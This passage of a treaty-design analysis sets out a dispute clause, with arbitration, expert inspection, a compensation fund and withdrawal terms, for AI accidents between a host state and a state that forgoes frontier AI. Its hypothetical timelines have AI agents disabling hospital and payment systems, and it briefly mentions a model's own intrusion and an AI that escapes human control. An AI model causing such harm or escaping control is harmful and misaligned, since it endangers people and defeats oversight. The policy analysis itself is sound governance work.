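Each paragraph answers a particular way for B's claim to fail, and A will have something to say against all of them.

| Paragraph | The failure it prevents | What A will object to |
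|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice and preservation | The developer deletes the records before B knows what happened | Vague complaints would force companies to store everything |
| 2. Expert fact-finding | The states argue for years about where the outage came from | Foreign experts could leak the model's design |
| 3. Interim orders | The agents keep running while the states look for arbitrators | One person could switch off a very valuable product on thin evidence |
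| 4. Default arbitration | A ignores the claim or appoints nobody | Outsiders would judge its regulators, and the appointing official might favour B |
| 5. The ICJ as an alternative | The arbitration breaks down before it starts | It chose arbitration to avoid a public court |
| 6. The fund | A loses and does not pay | It would pay before anyone had proved it did wrong |
| 7. No reservations | A keeps its promise on paper but opts out of the tribunal | Its military and intelligence systems must stay outside |
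| 8. Cover after withdrawal | A leaves while B is still looking for the cause | It would remain bound by a treaty it had left |

Several of these objections deserve an answer in the assurance itself. The emergency arbitrator's power is the most drastic, so the drafters could limit it to keeping a system off named foreign networks, which would let the developer keep serving its other customers. They could also have the order lapse after 60 days unless the experts' report supports it.

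A may already have accepted stricter inspection terms elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site once the Executive Council calls for an inspection, so ten days is generous. In that draft, both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. B could offer A both safeguards, provided that A approves the experts when it joins. If A could reject experts after an accident, it could keep rejecting them until the logs were gone.

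The assurance should also require the experts to run the original instructions word for word, because a test with slightly different wording may not reproduce what the agents did.

The choice of who appoints the arbitrators is sensitive. After the South China Sea award, Chinese officials complained that the judge who had appointed most of the arbitrators was Japanese. B could address this concern by agreeing on a list of possible arbitrators in advance and letting each party strike out a few names. B can accept an exception for military systems as long as the arbitrators decide what falls within it.

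American sanctions on ICC officials are a new reason for the fifth paragraph, which may seem unnecessary. New Lines Institute's *The United States Battles International Law* reports that sanctioned officials have their assets in the United States frozen and lose accounts with companies such as Amazon and PayPal, and that Americans who provide them with services risk up to 20 years in prison. In August 2026 the United States sanctioned the court's president.

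A host state with that kind of reach could make it hard for three private arbitrators to work. The treaty should therefore forbid penalties against anyone who works for the tribunal, the expert panel or the fund. It would also be prudent to hold the deposit in a currency other than A's and at a bank that does not depend on A.

### How quickly the host state may leave

Host states will want to be able to withdraw from an assurance quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives the best reason for allowing this. Finke imagines a treaty in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, while a few weaker states stay outside. One of them then acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends that a party be able to leave on four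 months' notice if extraordinary events justify it. With that notice period, the treaty's parties could still stay ahead of the outsider.

That notice period is shorter than most treaties require. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements examined in an earlier study. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, while the Paris Agreement and the superintelligence draft require a year.

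Finke also argues that if a treaty is too hard to leave, states may violate it instead of withdrawing. This is a fair point about A, since a host state that openly leaves is easier to deal with than one that quietly stops reporting incidents.

For an accident claim, though, four months is too short. Anthropic needed about seven months to find one intrusion by its own model. If A gave notice the week after such an accident, it would be out of the treaty before anybody knew there was something to claim. B could ask for a longer notice period, but that would take away the flexibility that Finke thinks host states need. Paragraph 8 of the clause avoids this conflict by letting A leave in four months while keeping it answerable for what happened before it left.

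The dispute clause also needs to remain in force after the treaty expires, for harm that occurred before expiry. Finke recommends that the treaty end after five years unless the parties agree on conditions for relaxing it or extend it by two years. If the clause expired with the treaty, B could have a good claim over an accident in the last month of the fifth year but no tribunal to hear it.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons offers a precedent for going further. A state must give twelve months' notice to withdraw, and if it is involved in an armed conflict when that period ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. An assurance could similarly keep A bound by its inspection duties while a claim about them is pending. But no state has tried to leave the nuclear ban treaty, and no state with nuclear weapons has signed it, so the rule has never had to restrain a powerful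 state. A would also point out that forgoing states could keep it bound forever by filing one claim after another. Limiting the extension to one year would be a reasonable compromise.

Finke also suggests that the parties might treat an absence of AI incidents as weak evidence that they can safely relax the limits. This could make A fight claims harder, because every finding against it would delay the day when its companies can grow again. Finke sees the opposite danger too, that someone who wants the limits to stay might cause incidents on purpose. If a treaty uses incident counts in this way, the count should exclude the fund's payments, or A will contest even the small ones.

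### The outage without a clause

Suppose the agents disable B's systems on 1 March 2030. In this first version, A has promised only due diligence, has not accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction, and has agreed to no dispute procedure. The developer takes 54 days to notice and another 30 to disclose it, as OpenAI did in the Australian case.

- **1 March 2030:** The agents disable hospital and payment systems in B.
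- **9 March:** B finishes restoring them.
- **12 March:** B writes to A, because the traffic came from servers there. A replies that it will ask the company.
- **24 April:** The developer finds out what its agents did.
- **24 May:** It tells B in an email with a two-page summary. B asks for the transcripts, and the company's lawyers refuse.
- **1 September:** B claims US$600 million. A answers that its regulators took every reasonable measure and declines to arbitrate.
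- **December:** The UN General Assembly asks the ICJ for an advisory opinion on the duties of states to prevent harm from AI.
- **April 2033:** The Court gives a general opinion, after the same 28 months that the climate request took. It makes no finding about the outage.
- **Late 2033:** A pays B US$10 million as a gesture of goodwill.

B has done nothing wrong in this sequence, but it has no forum for its claim. After the first summer, it is negotiating about a model that the developer has probably retired.

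### The same outage with the layered clause

Now suppose the treaty contains the eight paragraphs, A has deposited US$150 million, and the fixed sums total US$15 million for each day that payments and hospitals are both down. A can leave the treaty on four months' notice.

- **1 March 2030:** The agents disable the same systems.
- **2 March:** B notifies A and applies to the emergency arbitrator.
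- **3 March:** A orders the developer to preserve its records.
- **5 March:** The arbitrator orders A to keep the agents off hospital and payment networks in B.
- **9 March:** B finishes restoring its systems, assuming that the order does not shorten the outage.
- **12 March:** The experts begin work at the developer's offices.
- **1 May:** They report that the agents caused the outage and could do it again, because nobody has corrected the fault.
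- **31 May:** The fund pays B US$135 million.
- **1 June:** C notifies A of a dispute over its failure to inspect the developer.
- **1 July:** C starts arbitration. A appoints nobody.
- **31 July:** The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration appoints the missing arbitrator.
- **1 August:** A gives notice that it is leaving the treaty.
- **1 December:** A leaves. The arbitration continues.
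- **Early 2032:** The tribunal finds that A breached its duty to inspect.

B is paid in three months instead of three and a half years, and receives more than thirteen times as much. These dates are the clause's deadlines, and A could miss any of them. Even if every step took three times as long, B would have its money before the end of 2030.

Arbitration would add little to B's compensation. B might prove losses of US$90 million to US$150 million before a tribunal, so after the fund's payment it could gain US$15 million at most, less its lawyers' fees. B would do better to accept the fund's payment and leave the arbitration to C, which wants A to change its behaviour. If an accident caused larger and better documented losses, B would have a reason to pursue arbitration.

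C would win too late to gain much, because a tribunal can order a state to stop a breach only while the duty is still in force. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*, France promised New Zealand that it would keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years. In 1990 arbitrators found that France had broken that promise, but the three years had already run out, so they refused to order France to send the agents back. C would likewise get a declaration that A had failed to inspect, but A would not have to start inspecting. Extending the inspection duties by a year while a claim was pending would have kept inspectors in A until December 2031, but the extension would still have ended before the award.

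### Where the clause still fails

The fund is too small for a widespread accident. If one outage hit fifty forgoing states, the fixed sums would total US$6.75 billion, but a deposit of US$150 million would give each state only US$3 million. Even a levy that raised US$300 million a year would need more than 22 years to cover that total. The drafters could require each host state to insure the rest, but probably no insurer would cover an accident that hits so many states at once.

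The experts may not find the origin. If the developer has published the model's weights, someone unknown may have been running the agents on rented computers in several countries. Harm from AI may also often be deliberate. Finke cites a database that attributed 211 of the 370 AI incidents it recorded in 2025 to malicious actors. A will often argue, sometimes correctly, that a criminal was responsible. The fund should therefore pay whenever a system run in A probably caused the harm, and leave A to recover the money from the criminal.

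A could also refuse the experts entry. If it does, the treaty can require them to presume that the system caused the harm, so B would still be paid. But nobody would learn how the accident happened, and the agents might still be running. The emergency arbitrator's order would have no effect, as the order to release the *Arctic Sunrise* had none at first.

The clause does not help with an AI system that has escaped human control, because neither a preservation order nor a payment 90 days later will stop a system that no one can switch off.

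### A weaker version that a host state might sign

A great power may well reject the whole clause. B should then concede parts of it, starting with those that would have helped B least in the outage.

B could give up the ICJ alternative first, because it is a backup and the part of the draft that the United States and China are least likely to accept. B could next agree that C may ask for inspections but not for compensation. After that, B could let the emergency arbitrator issue public recommendations instead of orders. A developer with customers abroad might follow a recommendation, but B could not count on it.

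Compulsory arbitration is harder to give up, because it is the only part that could lead to a finding about A's regulators. If A will not accept it for everything, B could ask for it only on whether A preserved the records and whether it kept the deposit at the agreed level. Neither question involves A's safety policy or military secrets. Both matter, and Iran's failure to top up its security account shows how a fund can run down once the first crisis has passed.

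The assurance should keep the duty to give notice and preserve records, the experts the parties have already chosen, the fund, and continued cover after withdrawal for accidents that happened before it. With only these parts, B would still have received its US$135 million on 31 May 2030, and A would have faced no court and admitted nothing. The arrangement would be roughly insurance, and A could describe it that way at home.

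B should give less in return for this version. For instance, it could promise to stay out of frontier AI for five years at a time instead of indefinitely, so that A has to renew the deposit to renew the promise. To keep its threat not to renew credible, B could run a research programme below the frontier and open it to inspection.

If A refuses to set any money aside, B should not treat the assurance as enforceable, however strongly A words it. B would do better to ask for things that A delivers immediately, such as backup systems for B's hospitals, engineers to secure its payment networks, and places for B's inspectors in A's licensing office.
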